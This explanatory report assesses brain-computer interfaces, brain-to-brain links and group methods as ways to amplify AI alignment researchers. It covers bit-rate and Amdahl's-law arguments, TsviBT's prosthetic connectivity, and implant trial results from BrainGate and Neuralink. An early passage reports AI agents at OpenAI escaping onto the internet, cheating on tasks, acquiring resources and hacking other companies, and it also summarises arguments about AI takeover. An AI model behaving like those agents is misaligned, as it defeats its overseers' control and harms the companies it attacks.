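# Brain-computer interfaces, linked brains and collective intelligence as ways to get better alignment researchers

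## Why some people want to enhance alignment researchers, and what would count as success

A brain-computer interface (BCI) carries signals directly between a brain and a computer. The best-known ones let paralysed people move a cursor or send a text by thinking about it. Some people who worry about advanced AI want researchers who can think better than anyone does now, and they hope to get them by connecting brains to computers, connecting brains to each other, or organising people so that a group thinks better than its members. These are all forms of intelligence amplification, which means any method that raises people's ability to solve problems limited by thinking.

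The problem they most want solved is AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend and value. Developers train a modern system by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and the system can end up pursuing something they didn't intend. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet, coordinated to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources, and then hacked other companies. People could still shut those agents down. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI much smarter than humans would very likely pursue its own goals, that these would very likely be the wrong goals, and that we should expect human extinction if anyone builds such AI with today's methods.

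Researchers disagree widely about how hard alignment is. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The hope then is that AI systems will find the solution themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, is more pessimistic and said in an August 2026 debate that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align a superintelligence (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). His opponent, Geoffrey Irving of the new organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

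### Yudkowsky's proposal: stop, then augment

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make their case for enhancement in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think humans are nowhere near solving alignment, though they do not think it is unsolvable. Worse, they think humans cannot reliably tell a solution from something that merely feels like one. They compare this to alchemy. Knowing how to turn lead into gold ought to feel different from wrongly believing that you know, yet alchemists repeatedly fooled themselves. In most sciences, researchers who make this kind of error live to discover it and try again, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second attempt with superintelligence.

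Advocates of enhancement want researchers who judge their own ideas more accurately, and speed matters little to them. They imagine people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann who notice when they are rationalising and no longer expect clever ideas to work when they won't. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes, but they would not be systematically overconfident in unfamiliar areas.

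Christiano hopes to hand the alignment problem to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers can't would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody would know how to check its proposal. They call humans "pre-aligned" because the smartest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else, and a modestly smarter person would still have a human brain and human emotions.

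The proposal depends on a delay in AI development, because augmented researchers would need years or decades and could not win a race against an industry building unaligned systems in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares want AI companies shut down first, and they say outright that augmentation is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032. They are also unsure that augmentation would work at all, but they consider it the most promising of several things to try and think it deserves much more investment than it gets.

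Yudkowsky and Soares are discussing biotechnology, and mention genetically engineered researchers, so their argument applies to BCIs only if BCIs can produce the same sort of person. The argument also assumes that better judgement about one's own errors comes with higher intelligence, even at levels where there is nobody to observe. Einstein is a suggestive example, but he was chosen after the fact.

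### What seven standard deviations means

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), by TsviBT, a writer on the forum LessWrong and a leading advocate of amplification, aims to create many people whose cognitive abilities lie seven standard deviations above the mean. (About two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean.) TsviBT's reason, which resembles Yudkowsky's, is that getting safely through the creation of advanced AI will probably require solving philosophical problems that the current population can't solve in the time available, which TsviBT puts at some decades.

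If ability follows a normal curve, about one person in a billion is six standard deviations above the mean, and about one in a trillion is seven. Among the roughly eight billion people alive, we should expect eight at the first level and almost certainly none at the second, which would take around a hundred times the present population to produce one. On an IQ scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, seven standard deviations above the mean is a score of 205. No test can measure that, because there is no group of such people to calibrate it on. A researcher who now scores 145, as about one person in 740 does, would have to gain another 60 points.

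The figure is best read as "somewhat beyond the ablest person alive". TsviBT does not aim higher because changing the process that creates humans carries risks, and going further than necessary adds to them. No comparable argument shows that alignment becomes solvable at seven standard deviations rather than five or nine. The normal curve describes the middle of the population, and how ability is distributed so far out is guesswork. TsviBT is open about this kind of uncertainty and says that the numbers in the table comparing the methods are made up.

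### Three routes, and the devices they need

One route is to enhance a single brain with a BCI. Another is to link brains with a brain-to-brain interface, which reads signals from one brain and delivers them to another by stimulating it. The third is to organise people so that the group reasons better than its members would alone. TsviBT calls this "social software" and includes in it both the culture of a productive research group and tools such as git, which lets many programmers work on the same code at once.

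A BCI can record neural activity (reading) or alter it (stimulating). A computer can use a read-only device to infer what someone is trying to do, but the person still has to see or hear the computer's response. A device's channels are the separate sites at which it records or stimulates, such as single electrode contacts. Its bit rate is the information it conveys per second after allowing for errors. More channels do not guarantee a higher bit rate, since neighbouring electrodes may pick up much the same signal.

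Implants sit inside the skull. In *The Merge*, Vance describes the January 2024 operation on Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. A surgeon removed a disc of skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, a region that controls movement. The electrodes are close enough to the neurons to read their electrical signals. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) instead uses electrodes deep in the brain to send continual electrical pulses, mainly to treat movement disorders.

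Devices outside the skull avoid surgery but lose detail. Electroencephalography (EEG) records through electrodes on the scalp. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* puts the resolution of functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, at about a millimetre and a second, and a cubic millimetre of cortex holds tens of thousands of neurons. Ultrasound may do better, at around a tenth of a millimetre. Bridge Neurotech, a company covered in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026), has raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) stimulates the brain from outside the skull, using magnetic pulses to excite the tissue.

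### Why TsviBT prefers genes to electrodes

TsviBT is a leading advocate of amplification but calls ordinary BCIs "weaksauce". TMS probably gets the same verdict, because it might remove an inhibition or a bad state but would not raise the limit on a person's insight.

The main objection to BCIs is that the people programming the computer don't know how to write code that turns neural signals into something a brain could use for hard thinking. TsviBT is more hopeful about connecting brain tissue to brain tissue, because neurons already organize themselves usefully when connected to other neurons. But current implants offer fewer than 10,000 connections, and TsviBT guesses that extra wiring within one brain would need more than a million to have a major effect on problem-solving. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from. A link between two people might need around a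 hundredth as many connections, close to what existing hardware offers. TsviBT thinks that makes it worth trying, but doubts it would do much for philosophical ability.

Organising groups ranks little higher, because nobody can see or describe the core activity, human thinking, well enough to copy what works in one group and fix it when it fails in another.

The method TsviBT expects to work is germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell whose genome contains many variants associated with higher IQ. Existing genetic scores explain a little over 12% of the variation in measured IQ. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that, about a third, so raising the score by ten standard deviations should raise IQ by a little more than three, or about 50 points. From an average starting point, this yields a person with an IQ of about 150, less than halfway to TsviBT's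 target of seven standard deviations above average. Reaching the target would take stronger selection, better scores or unusually able parents. The main technical obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to get the chemical marks that control gene activity into the state that healthy development needs. Even with that solved, the children would have to grow up before they could do research.

That last difficulty is the best reason to look at BCIs and groups anyway, because both work with adults, including people who already do alignment research.

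TsviBT also gives a general reason to distrust easy gains, known as Algernon's law. If a simple change to the brain made people cleverer without a drawback, it would probably have evolved already. The law has exceptions, and one favours devices, because metal wires, radio and practically unlimited electric power were never available to evolution. The law is therefore a weaker objection to a BCI that adds something brains could not have grown than to methods that only increase or decrease the activity of existing tissue.

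### Merging with AI, and brain data for training it

People also place two other hopes in BCIs, and it is easy to credit one hope with evidence for another.

Vance explains that "the Merge" is a Silicon Valley phrase for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. OpenAI gave a milder version of the idea when it invested in the start-up Merge Labs in January 2026. Bloomberg put the funding round at $252 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* describes the attraction as a natural way for anyone to interact seamlessly with AI, at much higher bandwidth. This might well make people more productive. It is an awkward route to alignment, though, because a researcher whose thinking runs partly through an AI system needs that system to be trustworthy already, and the researcher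 was supposed to find out whether it is.

The other hope is to train AI on brain recordings. A person who rates a chatbot's answer may give the developer only one click, while a recording might show much more of the reaction behind it. The 16 specialists at the January 2023 workshop suggested learning human values from a very large collection of brain recordings, or using people's live neural responses as the reward signal that trains an AI. A device that only reads brain activity would be enough, and the approach could succeed without making anyone smarter.

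The workshop listed enhancing researchers as a separate item, and one version would have AI researchers share concepts and their context from brain to brain. Participants ranked the approaches they thought would help alignment most as the least feasible and the slowest to develop. The ranking came from a two-hour brainstorm, so it is little more than a set of informed guesses.

### Four questions to ask of every route

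1. Has it improved reasoning, or anything like research, in able people? Restoring a lost function is a different achievement. Arbaugh's implant gave back the use of a cursor, which most researchers have already. A treatment that lifts a tired or ill person back to normal says little about what it would do for someone at their best, and a higher score on a practised test may not carry over to a problem nobody has solved.

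2. How large is the gain? What counts as large depends on how hard alignment is. If Yudkowsky and TsviBT are right, the problem lies beyond everyone alive, and making a few hundred researchers 10% better leaves it there. If alignment yields to ordinary cumulative work, 10% is worth having. Small gains also add up when many people get them. Raise everyone by half a standard deviation and, on the normal curve, about seven times as many people will score above 160.

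3. Could it arrive in time? The workshop's organisers saw the slow development of hardware as a major risk for the whole approach, since advanced AI might come first. Yudkowsky and Soares deal with this by demanding a halt. Without one, a method has to work on people who are already adults, and soon.

4. Would it make AI safer on balance? An enhanced researcher can also do capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, whatever their aims. The workshop's write-up suggests that a technology which speeds up capabilities more than alignment should perhaps not count as an alignment approach at all. There is also value drift, a change in what a person or group cares about that they would not have endorsed beforehand. TsviBT considers that danger much greater for simulated brains than for the other methods. Yudkowsky and Soares play it down for modestly augmented people, though they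 do think it reasonable to worry that such a group might try to seize power, and would want its members visibly altruistic from the start, enhanced only slowly, and working inside a well-designed institution.

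## Theory: what a faster or wider connection to the brain could do for thinking

Engineers need a common measure to compare a BCI with a mouse or a voice, and the usual one is bit rate. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a paralysed person uses an implant to pick letters from an on-screen keyboard with N keys, and the device registers the intended key with probability P. Each choice then conveys

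log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

bits, and multiplying by the number of choices per second gives the bit rate. The first term is what a faultless choice conveys. The other two are negative and take away what errors cost.

Each choice among 32 keys conveys 5 bits if the user never makes an error, about 4 bits at 90% accuracy, and about 1.5 at 50%. Doubling the keyboard to 64 keys adds at most one bit per choice, so a designer usually gains more by improving speed and accuracy than by adding keys.

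The formula treats every key as equally likely, which is wrong for real text, since anyone who has read "th" can guess that "e" comes next. Someone typing 90 characters a minute without errors on the 32-key keyboard scores 7.5 bits per second by the formula. English text carries only about one bit per character once its predictability is taken into account, so the same person's rate is really about 1.5 bits per second.

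### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second, whatever the task. Their simplest example is a very good typist, who types 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word and one bit a character, that is 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and that picking one of them takes about 10 bits.

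Slow fingers might explain this, so Zheng and Meister look for tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, the competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder inspected it in 5.5 seconds, a rate of nearly 12 bits per second with hardly any movement. Another champion memorised a shuffled pack of cards at about 18 bits per second. The record for memorising long strings of binary digits is about 5 bits per second.

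The rates in the full table vary more than the headline figure of 10 bits per second suggests. Reading is listed at 28 to 45 bits per second and recognising objects at 30 to 50. Speech appears twice, at 13 and at 39, probably because the higher figure is adjusted less for the predictability of language. A range of 5 to 50 would be a fairer summary than 10, but even 50 is tiny next to what the senses take in. Each of the six million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, which adds up to 1.6 billion for the whole eye.

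Elon Musk has said that Neuralink exists to fix a "bandwidth problem", because fingers are too slow for communicating with AI. Zheng and Meister call this the Musk illusion. People feel able to do a thousand things at once because they could do any one of them in the next second, but in practice they do them one after another. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so he might as well use a telephone.

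In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain’s information* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but objected that unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates. A walker constantly corrects balance and foot placement, which Zheng and Meister's tasks do not measure. Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski later published a reply titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025).

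Paradromics, a company that makes BCIs, roughly estimates that describing a person's posture requires about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints, 10 possible positions for each, and 10 updates a second. This is too high by the standard Zheng and Meister apply to typing, because a knee's position now largely predicts its position a tenth of a second later. The true figure could still be well above 10 bits per second, but this hardly matters for research, which doesn't depend on controlling posture. Paradromics itself concludes, awkwardly for its industry, that if minds are so much slower than bodies, it is hard to argue that input and output are what hold people back.

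A more serious limitation is that the estimate counts only choices that show up in behaviour. A mathematician who thinks for an hour and then writes one line has conveyed a few dozen bits, but that figure doesn't measure the hour's thinking. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that people may have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings and treats its size as an open question, but doubts that a wider interface could simply release it. A recording may show a word becoming active in the language areas when it is only one of several the person might say. The person still has to select it, recognise it and stand behind it before it counts as something they have said, and extra electrodes don't speed that up much. Adding electrodes can bring large gains at first, especially for someone whose normal route to the muscles is damaged, but the gains then shrink.

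Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit. There is some evidence that the limit can shift a little. *开辟脑机接口“通信带宽”增强新范式* (2026), by the psychologist Fang Fang of Peking University, describes experiments on very fast speech. People with a faster alpha rhythm, a brain oscillation of around ten cycles a second, could follow faster speech. When the researchers sped up the rhythm by passing a weak alternating current through the scalp, listeners recognised more of the speech. Slowing the rhythm brought no such gain. Fang gives no figure for the improvement, and following faster speech is very different from having better ideas.

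### What faster input and output would save

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

times faster.

Suppose an alignment researcher spends a fifth of a 40-hour week on input and output, meaning typing, clicking and taking in text from a screen. A BCI that made this ten times faster would cut those eight hours to 48 minutes. The week's work would then take 32.8 hours, a speed-up of about 1.22. Even an interface that took no time would leave 32 hours of thinking, so the speed-up could not exceed 1.25.

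The one-fifth share is only an illustration, and someone who writes software all day may spend more of their time on input and output. If the share is half, the tenfold device gives a speed-up of 1.8 and the ceiling is 2. A researcher could become ten times faster overall only if input and output filled at least nine tenths of the week.

Assuming a tenfold improvement is also generous. People spend much of their reading time understanding the text, which a faster feed would not shorten. Healthy people also have good interfaces already. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, users conveyed about 5 or 6 bits per second with the mouse and less than 0.5 with the non-surgical BCI. Implants do considerably better than that, but they have to beat a mouse by a wide margin before this arithmetic applies to an able-bodied researcher.

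### Could faster feedback change the thinking itself?

Applying Amdahl's law this way assumes that the other four fifths of the week stay fixed, which can be wrong. Most people cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads but can do it easily with a pencil. Writing is slower than speaking, but it lets people do calculations they otherwise couldn't, because the paper holds the intermediate results.

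A BCI might do something similar. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment, collects the arguments. The hopes include holding 11 things in mind at once instead of 7, remembering more reliably, and sending a colleague a complicated mental model instead of spending an afternoon explaining it. TsviBT's *Prosthetic connectivity* gives the example of a person who watches a computation on a screen and adjusts its parameters by thought, for instance by inverting a matrix or redrawing a probability distribution. Someone who can try fifty variations in the time it used to take to try two may start to think about the problem differently.

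If so, the ceiling of 1.25 no longer holds. If the tenfold interface also made the remaining thinking 25% faster, the total speed-up would be about 1.5, with most of the extra coming from the faster thinking. The 25% is invented, since no one has measured such an effect in research, but it illustrates that a large gain would have to come from faster thinking.

It is less clear that this needs a connection to the brain. A keyboard and a good screen already give a fast loop, and TsviBT thinks most ideas for feeding information into the brain amount to very expensive augmented reality, nowhere near worth the surgery. One possible exception is data with no natural visual form, such as the internal activations of a neural network, which people study to learn what an AI system is computing. Thousands of these numbers on a screen would look like static, and the viewer would have to keep shifting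 gaze and attention to the few that mattered. An implant could deliver each number to the same few neurons every time, and the surrounding tissue might learn to use it.

Present-day stimulation is far too crude for that. In *Aren't you worried about mind control?*, the neural engineer Kozai (2026) compares it to putting a charge on the wires that run to every office in a building, so that everyone gets a garbled message and nobody knows who sent it or what to do about it. When researchers stimulate the hand area of the brain, people report buzzing from one electrode, tapping from the next and cooling from one further away. In the visual area, they see separate spots that don't add up to a picture. Engineers can't yet draw a face this way, so they are unlikely to be able to transmit the state of a neural network soon.

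### A constant factor, and Bostrom's objections

Even a real speed-up may give only a temporary advantage. niplav argues that "merging" with AI through a BCI mostly means interacting with it faster, since a person at a keyboard can already do everything the connected person could, such as rating the AI's answers or inspecting its internals. If the device made people twice as good at supervising an AI system, they would lose that advantage once the system became twice as capable.

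If AI capability doubles every year, a twofold advantage gains one year, and the 1.22-fold speedup from the Amdahl example gains about three and a half months.

This argument is convincing for supervision, where people have to keep up with a system that keeps growing. It is weaker if alignment has to be solved only once. Doubling the speed of research would cut ten years of work to five, which might be enough to finish before superintelligence arrives. The argument also assumes that the enhanced person does the same things faster. Yudkowsky and TsviBT want people who can do things nobody can do now, and they object that a BCI seems unlikely to produce such people.

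The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar view in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Brain surgery can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. A patient with severe Parkinson's disease may accept these risks, but a healthy researcher has less reason to. Devices outside the body can provide most of what a healthy person would want from an implant, and they are easier to upgrade. The retina can already send nearly ten million bits per second to the brain, where the visual cortex specialises in interpreting them. The slow step is then working out what the information means, and receiving more data doesn't speed that up.

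Bostrom is equally doubtful about downloading knowledge or sending thoughts from one brain to another, because brains don't store information in a common format. Each person's neurons come to represent a concept such as "prime number" in a way that depends on that person's history, so copying the pattern into someone else's brain would probably produce noise. Somebody would have to translate it first, and people already translate their thoughts into shared symbols when they talk.

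As niplav points out, Bostrom was asking whether BCIs could lead to superintelligence. A device could fall well short of that and still help an alignment researcher. The objection about the retina still applies to any device that mainly delivers information, but not to one that adds to the machinery for thinking.

### Connecting a brain to itself

TsviBT's alternative is to connect parts of one brain to each other instead of to a computer. A surgeon would implant electrodes in one place to detect when nearby neurons fire, and electrodes in another to make neurons fire. Wires or radio would link the two sets, so that activity in the first place triggered activity in the second. Nobody would have to decode the signals, because the neurons at each end would learn to use them. TsviBT calls this prosthetic connectivity, describes it as pure speculation, and advises against trying it without many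 animal trials.

More than half of the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, is white matter, which consists of long nerve fibres (axons) in a fatty coating. The coating makes the axons conduct quickly but also makes them thick, and space in the skull is limited. The argument is that a brain with so much of its space taken up by wiring probably needed more wiring than it could fit, so an artificial link that took up less space might let it do more. TsviBT isn't sure that wires are more compact than axons once everything is counted.

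The difficulty is the number of connections needed. The corpus callosum, the main bridge between the two halves of the brain, contains over 200 million axons, and there are many more within each half. A million new connections would add half a percent to the corpus callosum's total, and the 10,000 or so that current implants approach would add 0.005%. This is why TsviBT guesses that it would take more than a million.

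A million electrodes would also damage the brain. TsviBT worries about losing roughly 0.1% of the neurons in the cortex, which is about 16 million of roughly 16 billion, or 16 per electrode. The loss would be concentrated in the areas that do abstract thinking, because the electrodes would go there.

A commenter on TsviBT's overview, who spent several years studying this route before moving to alignment, thinks current implants already offer enough connections, because the brain's own regions are linked by relatively few. Burke Rosen and Eric Halgren estimated in 2022 that a typical pair of cortical areas shares about 6,200 axons if they are in the same hemisphere and about 1,300 if they are in opposite hemispheres. The commenter proposes placing around six implants in areas that matter for reasoning, each with 1,000 to 10,000 connections, for a total of 6,000 to 60,000. Surgeons already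 put 10 to 15 implants into some epilepsy patients to find where their seizures start.

TsviBT asked how this could be right when half the brain is wiring. The commenter answered that wiring is half the brain by volume because coated axons are bulky. The two sets of numbers are consistent. Rosen and Halgren divide each hemisphere into 180 areas, which gives 32,400 pairs between the hemispheres. At the typical 1,300 axons per pair, that makes 42 million axons. The total is higher because a few pairs have far more, which raises the average above the typical figure.

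So the disagreement is about what the new connections are for. It takes millions to noticeably increase the brain's total wiring, but only thousands to connect two chosen areas as strongly as a typical pair is connected naturally. TsviBT partly concedes this, and suggests that tens of thousands of connections might change how someone thinks if they joined areas that had almost no direct connection before. One idea is to send signals from the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and abstract thought, to the visual cortex, so that the person could apply visual pattern recognition to their own thinking.

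The commenter's evidence may also count against the whole scheme. If two areas cooperate well through 6,000 axons, perhaps they already have enough connections and 6,000 more would add nothing. TsviBT raises a similar worry that the brain may start with more long-range connections than an adult ever uses, in which case adults who needed more would already have unused ones available. Natural axons are also much better connections than electrodes. An axon ends at particular synapses, while an electrode excites whatever is near it. The electrode may also be unable to send the inhibitory signals that brains rely on, and it carries no feedback to the sending neuron that could help the link improve with use.

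Few experiments have addressed this question. The commenter is right that human trials have mostly dealt with movement and sensation, so their modest results are weak evidence about what implants in reasoning areas would do, and no evidence that such implants would work. The commenter also guesses that attaching extra brain tissue, real or simulated, would raise ability by at least seven standard deviations within about a month, if it worked at all. No one has observed a gain close to that size.

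The same equipment could connect two people's brains. TsviBT suspects this might not be much more interesting than conversation, but thinks the higher bandwidth could produce something new. BrainNet, the best-known attempt so far, sent yes-or-no answers.

### Algernon's law and its exceptions

If extra connections between brain areas are so useful, we might expect brains to have evolved more of them. This is Algernon's law again, TsviBT's general reason to distrust easy gains. The law is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence soon collapses. If the law holds, a proposed enhancement probably has a hidden drawback or doesn't work.

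Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg examined the exceptions in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). Some improvements had drawbacks that no longer matter. A brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which was a serious burden when food was scarce but is trivial for a researcher with plenty to eat. Evolution also favours whatever leaves more descendants, which is sometimes different from what we want. A person absorbed in an abstract problem for ten hours a day might not have left many. The plan to turn visual cortex over to abstract thought relies on this exception, since the person might well see worse afterwards. Finally, evolution could not produce some improvements, such as metal wires.

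TsviBT's case for adding connections relies mainly on the last of these exceptions. The exception seems fair, but it only explains why useful connections would be missing from the brain, not whether added ones would be useful. *Evolution of the human brain* attributes the limit on a brain's capacity to its architecture and the time its signals take, and an artificial link could in principle ease both. But Jiang describes a reason to be wary of speed. Over mammalian evolution, brains grew several thousandfold in volume while their rhythms stayed nearly the same, perhaps because muscles work at much the same pace in every mammal and the brain has to keep time with them. Larger brains seem to have kept that timing by growing a few very thick, fast axons to cover the longer distances. An electronic link would deliver signals several milliseconds earlier than an axon would, so a designer might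 have to slow it down before the neurons at the other end could use it.

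## Trials of implants and scanners that read the brain

Today, the people with implants that read the brain are paralysed or losing their speech, and nearly all their electrodes sit in or on the motor cortex. Engineers started there partly because they can check what they decode. They show a volunteer a sentence or a target, ask them to try to say or reach it, and record the neural activity during the attempt. They can then label the recording with what the volunteer was trying to do, which isn't possible for a mathematician's half-formed idea.

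### From a voltage to a word

A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse called a spike. When a paralysed person tries to speak or move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex still fire in roughly the pattern that would have moved the muscles. Injury or disease stops the signals from reaching the muscles, but an implant can record them in the cortex.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes each step for a speech implant at the University of California, Davis. The work is part of BrainGate2, an academic trial of implants for people with paralysis.

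1. Electrodes record voltages. Surgeons placed four arrays in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech, each with 64 needle-like electrodes 1.5 millimetres long. The equipment samples every electrode 30,000 times a second.

2. Software finds the spikes. It filters out slow brain waves, removes noise that the electrodes share, and counts a spike whenever the voltage drops past 4.5 times that electrode's typical fluctuation. It also measures the total power in the same frequency band, which includes activity too faint to count as separate spikes. Two measurements from each of 256 electrodes make 512 numbers, updated every 20 milliseconds.

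3. A decoder turns the numbers into sounds. This is a neural network trained on sentences the participant has already attempted. Every 80 milliseconds it estimates how likely he is to be attempting each of the 39 sounds of American English, or none.

4. A language model turns the sounds into words. Many word sequences fit the same uncertain string of sounds, so the model looks for the likeliest one in a vocabulary of 125,000 words. When the participant finishes a sentence, a larger language model re-ranks the best candidates. The final text typically appears about 1.8 seconds after he stops.

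Moving a cursor takes fewer steps. Every 10 milliseconds, a smaller network converts the activity at the 256 electrodes into a speed and direction, and a separate decoder clicks when it detects an attempt to squeeze the right fist. The participant began by imagining his hand on a mouse, but after a while he moved the cursor without thinking about his hand. Leigh Hochberg, who has run several of these trials, says in Scientific American's *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip* that a device is probably working well when its users can't explain how they just did something.

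### Nearly two years with a speech implant

The participant, known as T15, was 45 when he enrolled and has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. His speech was so impaired that he relied on expert interpreters, who could relay about 7 words a minute, and typing with a head-operated mouse was no faster. With the implant he averaged 56 words a minute. In the 22 months after surgery, he kept a full-time job and used the implant for 3,801 hours, mostly without a researcher in the house, producing nearly two million words.

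The paper also reports accuracy above 99%, which T15 reached at about 31 words a minute, not 56, when copying sentences from a screen and trying to voice them. He found it less effort to mouth the words silently, and copied sentences that way at about 50 words a minute with 96.5% of words correct. In his own conversations, he rated 53% of sentences as exactly right the first time and corrected another 13% himself. He marked another 26% as "mostly correct", a lenient category that included "very decision because you will see so many jokes". The remaining 8% or so were wrong.

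An earlier participant, in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023), reached 62 words a minute, but 23.8% of the words were wrong. Since then, accuracy has improved and the system has been made to work at home every day, but speed has changed little. At Zheng and Meister's one bit per character, 56 words a minute is about 4.7 bits per second before deducting for errors, about half their estimate for human behaviour in general.

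T15's cursor control, which uses the same electrodes, reached 2.9 bits per second on a grid of 196 small squares, or one correct click every 2.6 seconds. Card and colleagues also had him do the task with an eye tracker, which is cheaper and needs no surgery. The eye tracker was worse on the small squares, at 0.8 bits per second, but better on a grid of 36 larger squares, where it reached 2.6 bits per second and the implant reached 1.7.

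The study has only one participant, and his system is far from portable. Care partners spend about 20 minutes a day connecting cables to sockets fixed to his skull and starting a cart full of computers.

### Neuralink's cursor, its threads and the LINK trial

Neuralink had implanted more than 30 people by November 2026. Its device has 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads and sends data wirelessly, so users need no socket in the scalp. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) covers the company's January update, when it had 21 participants. Neuralink says people using an ordinary mouse reach 8 to 10 bits per second and reports that several participants have done better, including one who passed 10 in his first week. Participants have also typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements on a keyboard.

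That is a large improvement on earlier implants. Three people in a 2017 Stanford study managed between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. In 2024 Musk talked about reaching 100, but the results so far are closer to Zheng and Meister's prediction of about 10.

The implant in Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, partly failed. In the weeks after his operation in January 2024, some of the threads pulled out of his brain, which left fewer working electrodes and lowered his bit rate. Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’* quotes the company's May 2024 disclosure, and Arbaugh later said that 85% of the threads had detached. Engineers changed the software, and Neuralink says he then reached 8 bits per second. For the second patient, Alex, the surgeons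 reduced the brain's movement during the operation and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain's surface. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* reported no retraction in his case, though only about 39% of his electrodes were working.

The failure became an unplanned test of how much the number of working electrodes matters. Musk said that 10 to 15% of Arbaugh's electrodes, or 100 to 150, still worked. If that is right, Arbaugh got most of the way to the best reported scores with about a seventh of the electrodes. This supports Jiang's view that the gains from extra electrodes shrink quickly, at least for moving a cursor.

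Most of these numbers are Neuralink's own and come from its best users. The median result for all 30 participants would be more useful than another record. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms* (2026), a review, notes that most information about Neuralink's trial comes from registrations and blog posts. The Debrief's *Neuralink Submits First Human Clinical Data for Peer Review* reports that the company sent results from its first three patients to the New England Journal of Medicine.

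On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the launch of LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. A pivotal trial supplies the main evidence a company needs to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible, but the announcement gave neither the number of participants nor an end date, according to Silverman's Newsweek article *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) reports that participants will be followed for 24 months after implantation. If so, complete results can't arrive before the end of 2028, and the FDA would still have to decide whether Neuralink may sell the implant to patients, let alone to healthy people.

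### Slower than talking, level with a mouse

| Task | People with implants | Able-bodied people |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | 56 words a minute (T15) | about 160 words a minute |
| Typing | 22 words a minute (BrainGate), 40 (Neuralink) | 36 on a phone, 120 for a very good typist |
| Moving a cursor | 2.9 bits per second (T15), over 10 (Neuralink's best) | 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse |

The BrainGate typing result comes from *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), which tested two people who attempted to move their fingers as if on an ordinary keyboard. The faster one reached 110 characters a minute, with errors in 1.6% of words. An earlier implant that decoded imagined handwriting reached 90 characters a minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. The phone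 figure comes from a blog post, Live in the Future's *110 Characters Per Minute, 1.6% Errors*, and the mouse figure comes from Neuralink itself. The Brainfingers comparison found a lower rate for the mouse, so the figures in the cursor row depend a good deal on the test.

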